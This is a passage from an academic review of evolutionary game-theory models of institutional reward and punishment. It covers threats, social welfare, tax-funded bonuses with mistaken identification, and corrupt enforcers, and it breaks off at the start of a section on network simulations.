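*Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2010) describes a further advantage of threats. A reward is used up when somebody complies, but a threat that somebody obeys can be used again on the next person. In the 2017 chapter, Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest imagine a dictator with a single bullet who threatens everyone in the world in turn. Each person prefers obeying to being shot, so the dictator never fires. The same reasoning explains how a country of 300 million people can manage with relatively few prison cells, as long as some are empty. They add that being able to reuse threats also makes them easier to abuse.

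The multiplication effect works only if people know the order in which the ruler will deal with them and can't coordinate. If they could agree to disobey together, the ruler would need enough punishments for all of them.

A close counterpart in the evolutionary models is the small punishment budget, just above g/n per head, that can protect full cooperation but not establish it. Such a budget pays for one effective punishment per group, which deters all n players as long as they don't defect together. In a population that starts out defecting, they defect together without conspiring.

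The recovery costs that Chen and colleagues report, and the fact that punishment costs nothing under full cooperation, also support the claim that threats cost little when people obey them. But the players in these models don't respond to threats. They copy others who earn more, so punishment deters them only after someone has been punished and earned less as a result. An institution facing 99 defectors and one cooperator has to punish all 99, and keep punishing defectors until enough of them have switched. People who understand a threat in advance might switch without anyone being punished, in which case these models would overstate the cost of establishing cooperation by punishment.

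A credible threat can also cost money while everybody obeys it. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that a ruler with no budget can't threaten anyone with a costly punishment, and that if people can coordinate, the budget must cover potential violators as well as actual ones. The standing fee in Dong and colleagues' model is such an expense. Models that charge the institution only for the punishments it carries out omit this expense, so they make punishment look cheapest where cooperation is highest.

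Since threats cost the institution so little, it is surprising that rewards are common. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in *The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks*, observe that modern legal systems use rewards more and more. One explanation is that lawmakers often don't know what they can reasonably expect of each person. A law that punished everyone who failed to compose good music would punish nearly the whole population for something most people can't do, whereas a prize goes only to those who can. The models in this section can't capture this advantage of rewards, because they assume that cooperating costs every player the same amount, that the institution knows this amount, and that cooperation is always worth asking for.

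## Models that maximise social welfare

Social welfare includes the payoff that punished defectors lose and the benefit that cooperators produce for everyone else, both of which the institutional costs in the previous section leave out. A scheme that costs the institution little can therefore still be bad for the people who live under it.

Han and colleagues compared the effects of reward and punishment on social welfare for institutions as well as for peers. Their institutional model used 50 players, a mutation rate of 0.001 and a selection intensity of 0.1. A reward and a punishment of equal impact produced the same level of cooperation, as the formula for rare mutations predicts, but welfare stayed positive over a much wider range of impacts and efficiencies under reward than under punishment.

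Han and colleagues also show that welfare can fall while cooperation is high, so an institution that aims only to maximise cooperation can leave the population worse off.

### Welfare with a given number of cooperators

In the donation game, a population with i cooperators earns i(b − c) in total, whoever the benefits go to. Each reward then changes the total by (a − 1)θ and each punishment lowers it by (1 + â)θ, so with i cooperators among N players, welfare is

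$$W_{\text{reward}} = i(b-c) - i(1-a)\theta, \qquad W_{\text{punish}} = i(b-c) - (N-i)(1+\hat a)\theta$$

For the public goods game, (r − 1)c takes the place of b − c.

With 100 players, b = 2 and c = 1, the payoff gap is 1.02. If both incentives have an efficiency of 0.8, spending 1.3 per target has an impact of 1.04, slightly more than the gap.

| Cooperators | No incentive | Reward | Punishment |
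|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 7.4 | −200.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 37 | −67 |
| 90 | 90 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 74 | 100 |

For a fixed number of cooperators, no column has a higher payoff than the one without incentives, because an incentive with an efficiency below 1 can only reduce payoff. The institution's only reason to use such an incentive is that it moves the population towards the bottom of the table.

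Reward and punishment tie at 90 cooperators. When both have the same efficiency a, reward gives the higher welfare as long as the share of cooperators is below (1 + a)/2, whatever the spend. If the efficiencies differ but the impacts are equal, the dividing line is

$$x^* = \frac{a(1+\hat a)}{a+\hat a}$$

The threshold x\* also applies to averages over time, because welfare is a linear function of the number of cooperators and two incentives of equal impact send the population along the same path. Over any period, reward yields more welfare if the average share of cooperators is below x\*, and punishment yields more if it is above. When both incentives have an efficiency of 0.7, x\* is 85%. When reward has an efficiency of 1 or more, x\* is at least 100%, so punishment can never yield more welfare. Most of the disagreement about which incentive is better for welfare comes from using different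 average shares of cooperators in this rule.

### The best size for a reward

In their paper on institutional reward and punishment, Nguyen and colleagues look for the spend that maximises welfare. They use the same finite population and the same single episode as Duong and Han. With $v_i$ again the expected number of steps with i cooperators, total welfare under reward is

$$W(\theta) = V(\theta)\,\big[\,b-c-(1-a)\theta\,\big], \qquad V(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} i\,v_i$$

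The bracket is the net benefit that one cooperator yields in one step. V counts these cooperator-steps over the episode, so ten steps with 30 cooperators add 300 to it. With 100 players and very strong selection, V is about 25,900 if the impact is below the gap, 51,800 if it equals the gap and 30,900 if it is above. V is largest when the two are equal because the population then drifts for a long time. This drift also raises the institution's cost, but here it counts in the incentive's favour, because every extra step with cooperators adds to the total.

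Three regimes follow, depending on the efficiency of the reward.

When efficiency equals 1, the reward is a pure transfer, so the bracket stays at b − c whatever the spend, and welfare rises and falls with V. Nguyen and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak, slightly above the gap. With 100 players, the peak is at about g + 0.04/β.

**Efficiency below 1.** Each cooperator's reward now wastes (1 − a)θ, and at some efficiency this waste eats up everything that cooperation produces. Closing the gap takes a spend of g/a, and the bracket is still positive at that spend only if a exceeds

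$$a^* = \frac{c(N-1)+b}{Nb}$$

In a large population this is roughly c/b, and in the running example it is 0.505. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) had already derived the condition in a different form. Above a\*, welfare falls steadily once the spend has passed the neighbourhood of the gap. Below a\*, the curve beyond the gap either falls throughout or, at high selection intensity, falls, rises and falls again. (Nguyen and colleagues write "non-decreasing" for the first of these cases, but the derivative they calculate is negative there, so welfare falls.) Welfare is negative throughout the second hump, so spending nothing is better.

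When efficiency is above 1, every unit spent adds to the total, and welfare grows without limit as spending rises. Welfare dips on the way up if the selection strength β exceeds a threshold similar to the one for institutional cost, but lower. For 50 players, b = 2, c = 1 and an efficiency of 1.5, the threshold is about 0.8, compared with about 3 for institutional cost.

For efficiencies below 1, they also prove that the best spend is either zero or close to g/a, the amount that exactly closes the gap, and that the distance from g/a shrinks in proportion to 1/(aβ). The institution therefore only has to search a small interval and compare the result with spending nothing. Their example uses the running payoffs and an efficiency of 0.8, for which g/a is 1.275. At weak selection the best reward is zero, because players hardly respond and the waste brings no benefit. Once β passes a critical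 value, about 0.7 here, the best reward jumps to near 1.275 and stays there.

Even under very strong selection, no reward beats spending nothing on this measure unless the efficiency exceeds about 0.67, well above the break-even value of 0.505. This is because half of the episodes start with 99 cooperators and one defector. Without an incentive, the population then moves to full defection, but the welfare it earns along the way is credited to spending nothing.

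The same theorem holds for punishment, with g/â as the target and somewhat slower convergence, but the best punishment is usually zero. Nguyen and colleagues found a positive optimum mostly when the benefit of cooperation was far larger than its cost. In their example, with b = 5, c = 0.2 and an efficiency of 1, the best punishment is 0.240 at β = 1 and 0.254 at β = 10, close to the target of 0.2505.

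In the running example with β = 1 and a 90% cooperation target, the distance between the welfare optimum and the smallest sufficient spend of the previous section depends almost entirely on efficiency. At an efficiency of 1, the target requires a spend of 1.04 and welfare peaks at 1.06, so the two nearly coincide. At 0.8, the target requires 1.30 and welfare peaks at 1.27, so meeting the target means spending more than the optimum. At 1.5, the target requires only 0.69, while welfare keeps rising with every further unit spent. Nguyen and colleagues describe a systematic gap between the objectives, but in this example it seems serious mainly for rewards that create value.

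### When reward gives more welfare than punishment

Their last theorem compares the two incentives directly. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1), and write

$$q = \frac{H + 1/(N-1)}{H+1}$$

For populations of at least three, a reward yields at least as much welfare as a punishment of the same impact, at every size of punishment, exactly when

$$\frac{1}{a} \;\le\; 1 + q\left(1+\frac{1}{\hat a}\right)$$

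If both incentives are equally efficient, this simplifies to

$$a \;\ge\; \frac{N-2}{N+2(N-1)H}$$

With 100 players, H is 5.18 and the threshold is about 0.087, so a reward that wastes nine-tenths of its budget would still meet it. If a is at least 0.544, reward does better than punishment, however efficient the punishment is.

These bars look very low next to the table above, where punishment was ahead at 100 cooperators with a reward efficiency of 0.8. The averaging rule explains the difference. When the incentive is strong, an episode that starts from a lone cooperator passes through every state in about 1,035 steps. It spends equally long near both ends, so the average share of cooperators is one-half. An episode that starts from a lone defector ends after about 101 steps, all of them with 99 cooperators. Across the steps of both episodes, the average share is 54.4%, and in this model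 no incentive, however large, can raise it further. Setting x\* to at least 54.4% gives back the theorem exactly.

The theorem therefore amounts to the uncontroversial claim that reward is better for welfare than punishment when the population, averaged over the episode, is a little more than half cooperative.

Punishment can produce higher social welfare than reward even here, but only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with b = 5, c = 0.2 and a very wasteful reward, with an efficiency of 0.3. Against a punishment with an efficiency of 0.45, reward needs an efficiency of at least 0.27 to produce higher welfare at every impact, so it does. Against a punishment with an efficiency of 0.6, the threshold rises to 0.309, and punishment produces higher welfare at some impacts. With strong selection and an impact of 0.3, the totals differ by less than 1%.

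The theorem also compares rewards and punishments of equal impact, so it doesn't hold the budget fixed. According to the abstract, sufficiently efficient rewards outperform punishment "for any given budget", but the theorem's reward costs âθ/a per target, which in the example just given is twice the cost of the punishment it replaces. The result can fairly be read as a statement about money only when the efficiencies are equal, because the spending per target is then the same.

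### Counting the time when everybody cooperates

The sum used in these theorems runs from one cooperator to N − 1, so it includes every mixed state and omits the two uniform ones. Duong and Han used the same range when they calculated the institution's cost. The omission matters more for welfare, because full cooperation is the state the institution is trying to reach and the one where the costs of reward and punishment differ most.

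Nguyen and colleagues do not count this state, but it isn't hard to add. If new mutants are rare, the population is nearly always uniform. It spends a share w of its time in full cooperation, where w is the long-run cooperation level from Duong and Han's formula, and the rest in full defection. Average welfare per step is then

$$w\,N\,\big[b-c-(1-a)\theta\big] \;\text{ for reward}, \qquad w\,N\,(b-c) - (1-w)\,N\,(1+\hat a)\,\theta \;\text{ for punishment}$$

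The table compares the two ways of counting for the running example, with β = 1 and an efficiency of 0.8 for both incentives. The episode totals come from Nguyen and colleagues' formulas, and the long-run averages come from the two expressions above.

| Spend per target | Long-run cooperation | Episode total, reward | Episode total, punishment | Long-run average, reward | Long-run average, punishment |
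|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 35,300 | 35,300 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.27 | 40% | 38,600 | −66,800 | 30 | −98 |
| 1.30 | 88% | 38,500 | −68,200 | 65 | 59 |
| 1.35 | 99.7% | 37,900 | −70,500 | 73 | 99 |
| 1.40 | 100% | 37,200 | −72,900 | 72 | 100 |

Judged by episode totals, punishment gives very poor welfare at every size, so by that measure an institution should never use it. Judged by long-run averages, punishment still does very badly if it is slightly too weak, but a small increase makes it nearly perfect. A spend of 1.35 deters defection so reliably that the institution almost never has to punish, and the population keeps practically all the gains from cooperation. Reward at an efficiency of 0.8 permanently loses about a quarter of the gains, so its best long-run average is 73.

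The best reward changes too. The episode total is highest with a reward of about 1.27 per cooperator, but the population then cooperates less than half of the time. Raising the reward by 0.08 would bring cooperation to nearly 100% and more than double the long-run average. The episode total does not reflect this gain because it adds up fewer steps when the population reaches full cooperation faster.

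The averaging rule gives the new bar for reward directly. With equal efficiencies, reward beats punishment only if

$$a > 2w - 1$$

At 90% cooperation that means an efficiency above 0.8, and at 99% above 0.98. The figure of 0.087 therefore depends on where the sum stops. If rewards waste anything at all, punishment does better in the long run, provided it is strong enough and mutations are rare enough. In the b = 5 example, where Nguyen and colleagues' accounting gives punishment an advantage of under 1%, full cooperation is worth 480 to the population under punishment and 410 under a reward with an impact of 0.3.

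Several things weaken this verdict in favour of punishment. In Dong and colleagues' model, a punishing institution goes on charging its standing fee when there is nobody to punish. The verdict also depends on mutations, or random changes of strategy, being rare. If they are frequent enough to keep the average share of cooperators below 90%, a reward with an efficiency of 0.8 is better again. The limited evidence on humans suggests that mutations are not rare. Han and colleagues' calculations for 50 players cover the whole endless process, including uniform states, and still favour reward over a wide range. The rule predicts this, because at their weak selection intensity cooperation stays well short of complete unless the impact clearly exceeds the gap.

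Punishment also lowers welfare while cooperation is getting established. Suppose that everybody defects at first, the spend is 1.40, and one mutant appears every 10,000 steps. A lone cooperator has about a 9.5% chance of taking over, so full cooperation takes about 105,000 steps to arrive. Until then, the institution punishes 100 defectors at a loss of 252 per step, whereas reward would cause no loss. Once everybody cooperates, punishment gains 28 per step over reward, so it needs about nine times as long as the wait to catch up. The threat of punishment is clearly better for a population that already cooperates. For one that starts in universal defection, the choice depends on how long the institution will last and how patient people are.

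An institution can switch from reward to punishment as cooperation spreads, but the best switching point depends on whether it minimises its own cost or the loss of welfare. If both incentives are equally efficient, an institution that minimises its own cost, as in Duong, Durbac and Han's scheme, switches when half of the population cooperates. One that minimises the loss of welfare for the same impact should keep rewarding until the share of cooperators reaches (1 + a)/2, where a is the efficiency of the incentives. At an efficiency of 0.8, this is 90%. Between 50% and 90%, punishment costs the institution less than reward, but the saving is smaller than the defectors' losses. Nguyen and colleagues suggest extending their welfare analysis to mixed schemes. They also suggest studying unequal rates of mutation from the two uniform states, which they expect could change the welfare results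 substantially.

### Paying the punishers

An institution might also lose less welfare by paying different people. Nguyen and colleagues study peer and institutional incentives together, in a model where the institution can choose among plain cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and peer rewarders. In a large well-mixed population, a subsidy of α to punishers outweighs their disadvantage against plain cooperators as long as the share of defectors is below α/ε, where ε is the cost of punishing.

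The subsidy can therefore be very small, and in the examples it is 1/12. With a punishing cost of 1, this gives punishers an advantage over plain cooperators whenever fewer than one player in twelve defects. The punishers then replace these second-order free riders instead of drifting away, and a population of punishers is stable if their fines are large enough to deter a defector. A reward for everyone who cooperates has to be larger because it must close the whole payoff gap. At an efficiency of 0.8 and under full cooperation, a subsidy of 1/12 wastes less than 0.02 per player, while a reward of 1.3 wastes 0.26.

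Paying punishers a subsidy this small protects cooperation but doesn't create it, because full defection stays stable in all of the cases studied. Punishers also look the same as plain cooperators when nobody defects, so an institution that pays them has to know who would punish a defector. Otherwise, many plain cooperators would claim the subsidy.

The general theory in that paper also shows that all four types can coexist in a stable balance only if the subsidy to punishers divided by the cost of punishing, plus the subsidy to rewarders divided by the cost of rewarding, equals exactly 1, where each subsidy is measured relative to any payment to plain cooperators. No real institution could set payments that precisely, so in practice at least one type disappears.

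### What total payoff leaves out

Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation versus social welfare*, extend the argument beyond incentives by reviewing the main mechanisms that sustain cooperation, including reciprocity and optional participation as well as reward and punishment. They argue that most of these mechanisms carry hidden costs to individuals or institutions, so maximising cooperation can reduce the population's total payoff. They recommend that people who design interventions for social good make welfare, rather than cooperation, the main objective.

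The case against judging outcomes by cooperation alone is convincing. Cooperation that costs more than it yields is hard to defend, and the tables above contain many examples. It is less clear whether total payoff is the right measure to use instead.

One difficulty is that rewards with an efficiency above 1 raise welfare even when they do not increase cooperation. With 100 cooperators, b = 2, c = 1 and an efficiency of 1.5, a spend of 0.8 per player is enough to sustain cooperation at β = 1, and welfare is 140: 100 from cooperation and 40 from the reward itself. At a spend of 10, welfare is 600, but cooperation still contributes only 100. Paying defectors at the same efficiency would add the other 500 just as well, so the way to get the highest total would be to pay everybody, whether or not they cooperate. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues observed in 2025 that the maximisation becomes trivial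 in this case and concentrated on efficiencies below 1.

Efficient rewards can exist. An arts fund that prints its donors' names in a programme spends very little, and some donors may value the mention a good deal. But nobody would value a thousand mentions a thousand times as much. The models assume that efficiency stays constant at any scale, which is why welfare can grow without limit. A fair comparison would report the welfare produced by cooperation separately from the welfare the incentive itself adds or destroys. Otherwise, a scheme could appear to solve the dilemma well only because its rewards are worth more to recipients than they cost the institution.

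The other difficulty is that total welfare does not depend on how payoffs are distributed. In a population of 50 cooperators and 50 defectors with no incentive, the running example gives a total of 50. The defectors earn 1.01 each and the cooperators lose 0.01 each, so the free riders take the entire gain. A reward with an impact of 1.04 raises the cooperators to 1.03 and leaves the defectors where they were. A punishment of the same impact leaves the cooperators at −0.01 and lowers the defectors to −0.03. Both incentives make the two groups' payoffs almost equal. Anyone who cares about free riders profiting at others' expense will see some value in that, but it is not counted in the total.

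Whether the players prefer reward or punishment also depends on who pays for the reward. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues assume that it comes from an outside budget. Under full cooperation, with a spend of 1.3 per player and an efficiency of 0.8, each of the 100 players has 2.04 and the outside funders have paid 130, so total welfare is 74. Under punishment, each player has 1 and the funders have paid nothing, so total welfare is 100. Punishment therefore gives higher welfare, but the players would prefer the reward. If they had to fund it themselves, they would have only 0.74 each and would prefer punishment.

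The models also treat every punishment as a pure loss. That describes a prison sentence reasonably well, but a fine moves money from the defector to whoever collects it. If the institution keeps the fines and welfare includes what it collects, each punished defector lowers the total by θ instead of (1 + â)θ. With 50 cooperators in the running example, punishment then gives −15 instead of −67, and reward is better only up to a cooperation level of 1/(2 − a), or 83%, instead of 90%. However, an institution funded by fines has an incentive to let some defection continue.

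## Taxes, administrative costs and mistaken identification

Most of the institutions described so far have outside funding and know who cooperates. *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation* (2025), for example, assumes an institution with an existing budget and complete information about the population. Duong and Han do not model the funding either, though they point out that paying into the budget is itself a social dilemma. Vaccario and colleagues drop both assumptions, with a government that is funded by the income tax described earlier and makes mistakes about who cooperated.

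### The smallest bonus that works

In each round, every player meets four others at random and plays the same strategy against all of them, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 introduced earlier. Let f be the share of cooperators (x in earlier sections). A cooperator earns 12f on average, because it earns nothing against defectors. A defector earns 4(1 + 4f). A defector's advantage is therefore 4(1 + f), which grows from 4 to 8 as f rises from 0 to 1.

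The government judges each player correctly with probability p, its accuracy. A cooperator therefore receives the bonus b with probability p, and a defector receives it by mistake with probability 1 − p. On average, the bonus adds only (2p − 1)b to the advantage of cooperating, so the smallest bonus that closes the gap is

$$b^* = \frac{4(1+f)}{2p-1}$$

When 70% of players cooperate, the smallest sufficient bonus is 6.8 at perfect accuracy, 8.5 at 90% accuracy and 17 at 70%. At 50% accuracy, the government hands out bonuses at random, and no bonus is large enough.

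### What taxes can pay for

The tax, at a rate α, applies to bonuses too, so the government gets part of each one back. Leaving aside its administrative costs (identification and repairs), the largest bonus it can afford is

$$b^{\max} = \frac{4\alpha\,(1+3f-f^2)}{(1-\alpha)\,[\,fp+(1-f)(1-p)\,]}$$

The numerator is the tax per head on game payoffs, and the term in square brackets is the share of players who receive a bonus. The table uses a tax rate of 40% and a cooperation level of 70%.

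| Accuracy | Share of players paid | Smallest effective bonus | Largest affordable bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| 90% | 66% | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| 70% | 58% | 17.0 | 12.0 |

As accuracy falls, the government can afford a larger bonus, but only because it overlooks more cooperators and divides the money among fewer people. The bonus needed to sustain 70% cooperation rises much faster, and below an accuracy of about 80% this government can't afford it.

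*Should the government reward cooperation?* (Schweitzer, Verginer and Vaccario, 2021) shows, in an earlier version of the model, how much tax each level of cooperation requires. With perfectly accurate identification and no administrative costs, a 25% tax sustains 50% cooperation, a 30% tax sustains about two-thirds, and a 40% tax is just enough to sustain full cooperation. At 75% accuracy, the 40% tax sustains only 50% cooperation, and the 25% tax is too low to fund an effective bonus.

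At a 40% tax with perfect accuracy, the government's own surplus is largest when only 30% of players cooperate, because beyond that point additional cooperation costs more in bonuses than it adds in tax.

### Why full cooperation is out of reach

So far the players always choose whatever pays more. Vaccario and colleagues also consider players who sometimes choose the worse option, with β measuring how reliably they follow the difference in income. To hold cooperation at f, the bonus must then exceed b\* by

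$$\frac{1}{\beta(2p-1)}\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

This extra payment resembles the safety margin in Duong and Han's formula, except that it doesn't shrink with population size. Their margin is divided by N − 1, so it soon becomes negligible. At β = 1 and perfect accuracy, holding cooperation at 99% takes an extra payment of 4.6 on top of a gap of about 8, and this amount grows without limit as the cooperation level f approaches 100%. With a 40% tax, cooperation reaches only about 84%, even if identifying cooperators is free and infallible.

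Administrative costs lower the ceiling further. The government pays to identify cooperators, and this cost grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. It also pays a mitigation cost to repair the damage each defector causes, as when a state cleans up avoidable pollution.

Mitigation costs create a tipping point. Suppose repairs cost 2 per defector and the tax on game payoffs is 40%. If everybody defects, the tax raises 1.6 per head, which doesn't cover the repairs, so nothing is left for bonuses. At 90% accuracy and β = 1, the budget balances at two levels of cooperation, about 11% and about 65%. The lower one is unstable. If cooperation falls slightly below it, repairs take more of the budget, the bonus becomes too small and cooperation collapses. If cooperation rises slightly above it, the savings on repairs pay for larger bonuses and cooperation climbs to 65%. At 80% accuracy, the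 same government sustains no more than about 2% cooperation, whatever the starting level, but it would sustain 62% if somebody else paid for the repairs.

Schweitzer and colleagues describe one way to avoid the ceiling. If players compare the total income of all cooperators with that of all defectors, bonuses become unnecessary once about 65% cooperate. But at that point a defector still earns nearly twice as much as a cooperator, and the cooperators' total is larger only because there are more of them. Players who decide this way are joining the bigger group. Some people may behave like this, but assuming that everyone does removes much of the dilemma.

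### Adjusting accuracy

A government might save money by checking less carefully once most people cooperate. Vaccario and colleagues test a "naive" policy that sets accuracy at 1 − f/2, where f is the share of people who cooperate. When 70% cooperate, accuracy is 65%. The smallest effective bonus is then 22.7, but the government can afford at most 12.4, so cooperation falls. Under this policy, accuracy declines just as the temptation to defect grows. With a 40% tax and no administrative costs, cooperation settles at 50%, compared with 84% under perfect accuracy.

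The table lists the simulated policies. In the first three, repairs cost about 3.8 per defector and outside funding pays for identification. In the last two, repairs cost 2 and the government pays for identification.

| Policy | How accuracy changes | Cooperation reached |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Falls as cooperation rises | About 35%, or collapse, depending on the start |
| Adaptive, target 60% | Rises below the target, falls above it | Endless swings between about 40% and 80% |
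| Pressing, target 100% | Rises as long as anybody defects | High and stable, from many more starting points than the naive policy |
| Adaptive, target set at the highest affordable level | Rises below the target, falls above it | Collapse from most nearby starting points |
| Optimal accuracy | Moves to the best accuracy and stays there | The highest affordable level, if enough players cooperate at the start |

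The swings occur because a target of 60% is too low to be stable in this setting. Around that level, a rise in cooperation reduces repair costs so much that less accuracy is needed to sustain cooperation, so small departures from the target grow. Higher targets can be stable.

Greater accuracy keeps raising cooperation only if its cost does not come out of the budget for bonuses. Suppose identification costs the government 0.1 × ln(p/(1 − p)) per player, which is 0.22 at 90% accuracy and 0.69 at 99.9%. With a 40% tax, repairs at 2 per defector and β = 1, the budget sustains 57% cooperation at 90% accuracy, 67% at about 98%, and 58% at 99.9%. Beyond about 98%, each improvement takes more from the bonuses than it saves by reducing mistakes. The adaptive policy fails for the same reason when it aims for the highest affordable level. If cooperation falls, the government buys more accuracy and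 has less left for bonuses, so cooperation falls further.

Vaccario and colleagues define the optimum as the highest total payoff from the games, which in this model is the same as the highest cooperation but leaves out administrative costs. In the example just given, accuracies of 90% and 99.9% produce nearly the same cooperation, but after subtracting the costs of repairs and identification, the average player is about 0.4 per round better off at 90%. The accuracy that maximises welfare is always a little below the one that maximises cooperation, because near the peak, reducing accuracy slightly saves on identification and loses almost no cooperators.

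### When the players pay

A tax-funded bonus is a transfer between players, so mistaken bonuses don't lower the total payoff, but administrative costs do. Mistaken bonuses also raise the tax needed for a given level of cooperation and make cooperators pay for defectors' bonuses. If identification is free and 90% accurate, and repairs cost 2 per defector, the average player earns 9.4 per round after repairs at the 65% cooperation above, compared with about 2.2 without a bonus.

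A government funded by taxes, unlike an outside sponsor, has the least to spend at the start. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest starting with a high tax and lowering it later, which applies when players compare group totals. When players compare their own incomes, the required bonus keeps rising with cooperation and the tax has to stay.

The tax could also weaken the incentive. Taking the same fraction of everyone's income doesn't change which strategy earns more, but a 40% tax shrinks every difference in take-home income by 40%. In Vaccario and colleagues' model, players compare incomes before tax. If they compared incomes after tax, the extra payment for players' mistakes would be two-thirds larger.

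Taxes can pay punishers instead of cooperators. In *Mercenary punishment in structured populations* (2021), every player pays a compulsory tax and only punishers share the proceeds. All players end up defecting without the tax, but punishers and cooperators who don't punish coexist when the tax is 0.2.

### Fines that raise revenue

A fine could relieve the budget, since it brings money in. The models that come closest to asking this question mostly don't count it that way. Perc (2012), in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, keeps an account balance for a punishment pool:

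$$\text{balance} = (\text{fee}\times\text{share of punishers}) - (\text{fines imposed})$$

In this model fines are an expense, and each unit taken from an offender costs the pool one unit. With a fee of 1 and a fine of 2, a population of punishers and defectors must be at least two-thirds punishers for the pool to stay solvent. Perc finds that the pool can be solvent only after the second-order free riders have died out. If the fines were income, the pool's balance would never be negative, although the pool would still need players willing to support it.

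Some models give the money to other players. In *Local Wealth Redistribution Promotes Cooperation in Multiagent Systems* (2018), a levy on payoffs above a threshold goes to the co-player. If two cooperators earn 1 each and a defector who exploits a cooperator earns T, the levy removes the dilemma once its rate exceeds (T − 1)/(T − θ), where θ is the threshold. For T = 1.5 and θ = 0, that rate is one-third. Two cooperators pay each other the same amount, so the levy costs them nothing. In *Evolutionary branching and consistency in human cooperation* (2023), players can cut free riders' share of a group benefit and give the amount cut to consistent cooperators. With no cap on the transfer, everybody eventually volunteers, though this outcome does not have the highest payoff.

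Adding fines to Vaccario and colleagues' budget lets the government close the gap by fining everyone it takes for a defector, or by combining a fine and a bonus that add up to b\*. It can then choose the split so that the fines pay for the bonuses and it needs no tax for them. At 70% cooperation and 90% accuracy, it would fine 34% of players 5.6 each and pay the other 66% a bonus of 2.9. The fine would be 0.5 and the bonus 4.5 when almost nobody cooperates, and 9 and 1 when almost everybody does. The cheapest way to balance the budget is again to start mostly with rewards and finish mostly with punishment, but bonuses no longer disappear when cooperation is low. The government would still need taxes for repairs and identification.

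Mistakes matter more under this scheme. Near full cooperation, one cooperator in ten would lose 9 of the 12 it earned because of a mistake. A model in which players only compare average incomes cannot represent the resentment this would cause.

Fines can give a government a strong incentive to tolerate defection. If identification is perfectly accurate, the smallest effective fine raises 4 per head when everybody defects, about 2 at 70% cooperation and nothing at full cooperation. A government that cared only about revenue could set the fine slightly below 4 in a population of defectors, who would keep defecting and hand over nearly everything they earned.

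### Enforcers who take bribes

Besides making honest mistakes, an enforcer may take money to ignore someone they know defected. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models this with two populations, players and umpires, who both copy whoever earns more. Two players each pay an umpire a fee of 0.2 before a donation game with b = 1 and c = 0.5. An honest umpire fines defectors 2, while a corrupt one takes a bribe of 0.2 from them instead. Umpires do not keep the fines, so honest umpires earn nothing from punishing defectors.

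Players can spend 0.1 to find out whether their umpire is honest and leave if they don't like the answer. Those who check are "prudent" and those who don't are "optimistic". The population then goes round in a cycle:

1. When umpires are honest, checking is a waste of money, and optimistic cooperators take over.
2. Nobody offers bribes, so corrupt umpires earn the same as honest ones. The occasional defector, who appears through random experimentation, gives corrupt umpires a small advantage, and they spread.
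3. Once fewer than one umpire in six is honest, the expected penalty for defecting is below the 0.5 that it saves. Cooperation collapses.
4. Cooperators who check their umpire now do better than those who don't. They refuse to play under corrupt umpires, who lose more in fees than they gain in bribes, and honesty returns.

With honest umpires and optimistic cooperators, each player earns 0.3 per game. When all umpires are corrupt, the population settles at three-quarters prudent cooperators, who pay for information and then decline to play, and one-quarter optimistic defectors. The average payoff is then −0.1, lower than it would be with no game and no umpires.

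In simulations with 50 players and 10 umpires, an average of about two-thirds of umpires were honest over time. With larger populations or more experimentation, the cycle can settle into a steady level of corruption. When experimentation is very rare and players always copy higher earners, the long-run ratio of honest to corrupt umpires doesn't depend on the size of the fine, as long as the fine deters defection. A larger fine lets cooperation survive with fewer honest umpires but doesn't keep them honest. Honesty recovers when information is easy to obtain, so Lee and colleagues see transparency as the main remedy.

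In *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society* (2013), players can bribe their way out of institutional punishment, and corruption becomes more common as that punishment becomes more severe. Under severe punishment, the players who fund the institution lose their dominance and cooperation declines. If the punishment is a tenth as severe, peer punishers emerge and largely maintain cooperation despite the corruption.

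Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised tax compliance and evasion from a spatial evolutionary game perspective*, reach the opposite conclusion. Their taxpayers and tax evaders play a public goods game under regulators who either fine evaders or take a bribe worth a fixed fraction of the fine. Raising the fine from 1.1 to 1.6 lowers the multiplication factor at which compliance first appears from about 2.4 to 1.75. Compliance is hardest to achieve when the bribe is about 45% of the fine, because much smaller bribes don't tempt regulators and much larger ones cost evaders nearly as much as the fine.

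Their support for heavy fines depends partly on how the model treats bribes. In the equations, the bribe an evader pays grows with the fine but the regulator's income from it does not, so a higher fine makes evasion more expensive without making corruption more profitable. The finding that better-paid regulators are more honest has a similar weakness. Taxpayers' contributions supposedly fund the salaries, but the model never deducts the salaries from anybody's payoff, so raising them costs nothing.

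The effect of corruption also depends on who pays the bribes. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (Liu and Chen, 2022) finds that corruption reduces cooperation when cooperators are more inclined than defectors to bribe. When defectors are more inclined to bribe, strong leaders can still sustain contributions if the economic potential is weak.

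Corruption doesn't always destroy cooperation, because enforcers who defect while punishing others benefit from their own immunity and so have a selfish reason to keep punishing. In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) start from this arrangement and find that small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise it, after which honest punishers spread. The resulting societies are highly stable and better off than the corrupt ones.

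## Simulations on networks

The formulas in the previous sections assume that anyone may meet anyone, so a single number, the share of cooperators, describes the whole population. But people deal mostly with neighbours, relatives and colleagues, so it also matters where the cooperators are in the network. A network of ten thousand players has far too many possible arrangements for an exact calculation, so researchers either approximate or simulate every player. Simulations can also test incentives that depend on a player's surroundings, which formulas for the average population leave out.

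The standard network is a square lattice whose edges wrap around, so that every player has exactly four neighbours. A typical round goes like this:

1. Each player plays the game with all four neighbours and adds up the payoffs.
2. The institution adds an amount θ to the score of each cooperator who qualifies for a reward, or subtracts it from the score of each defector it punishes.
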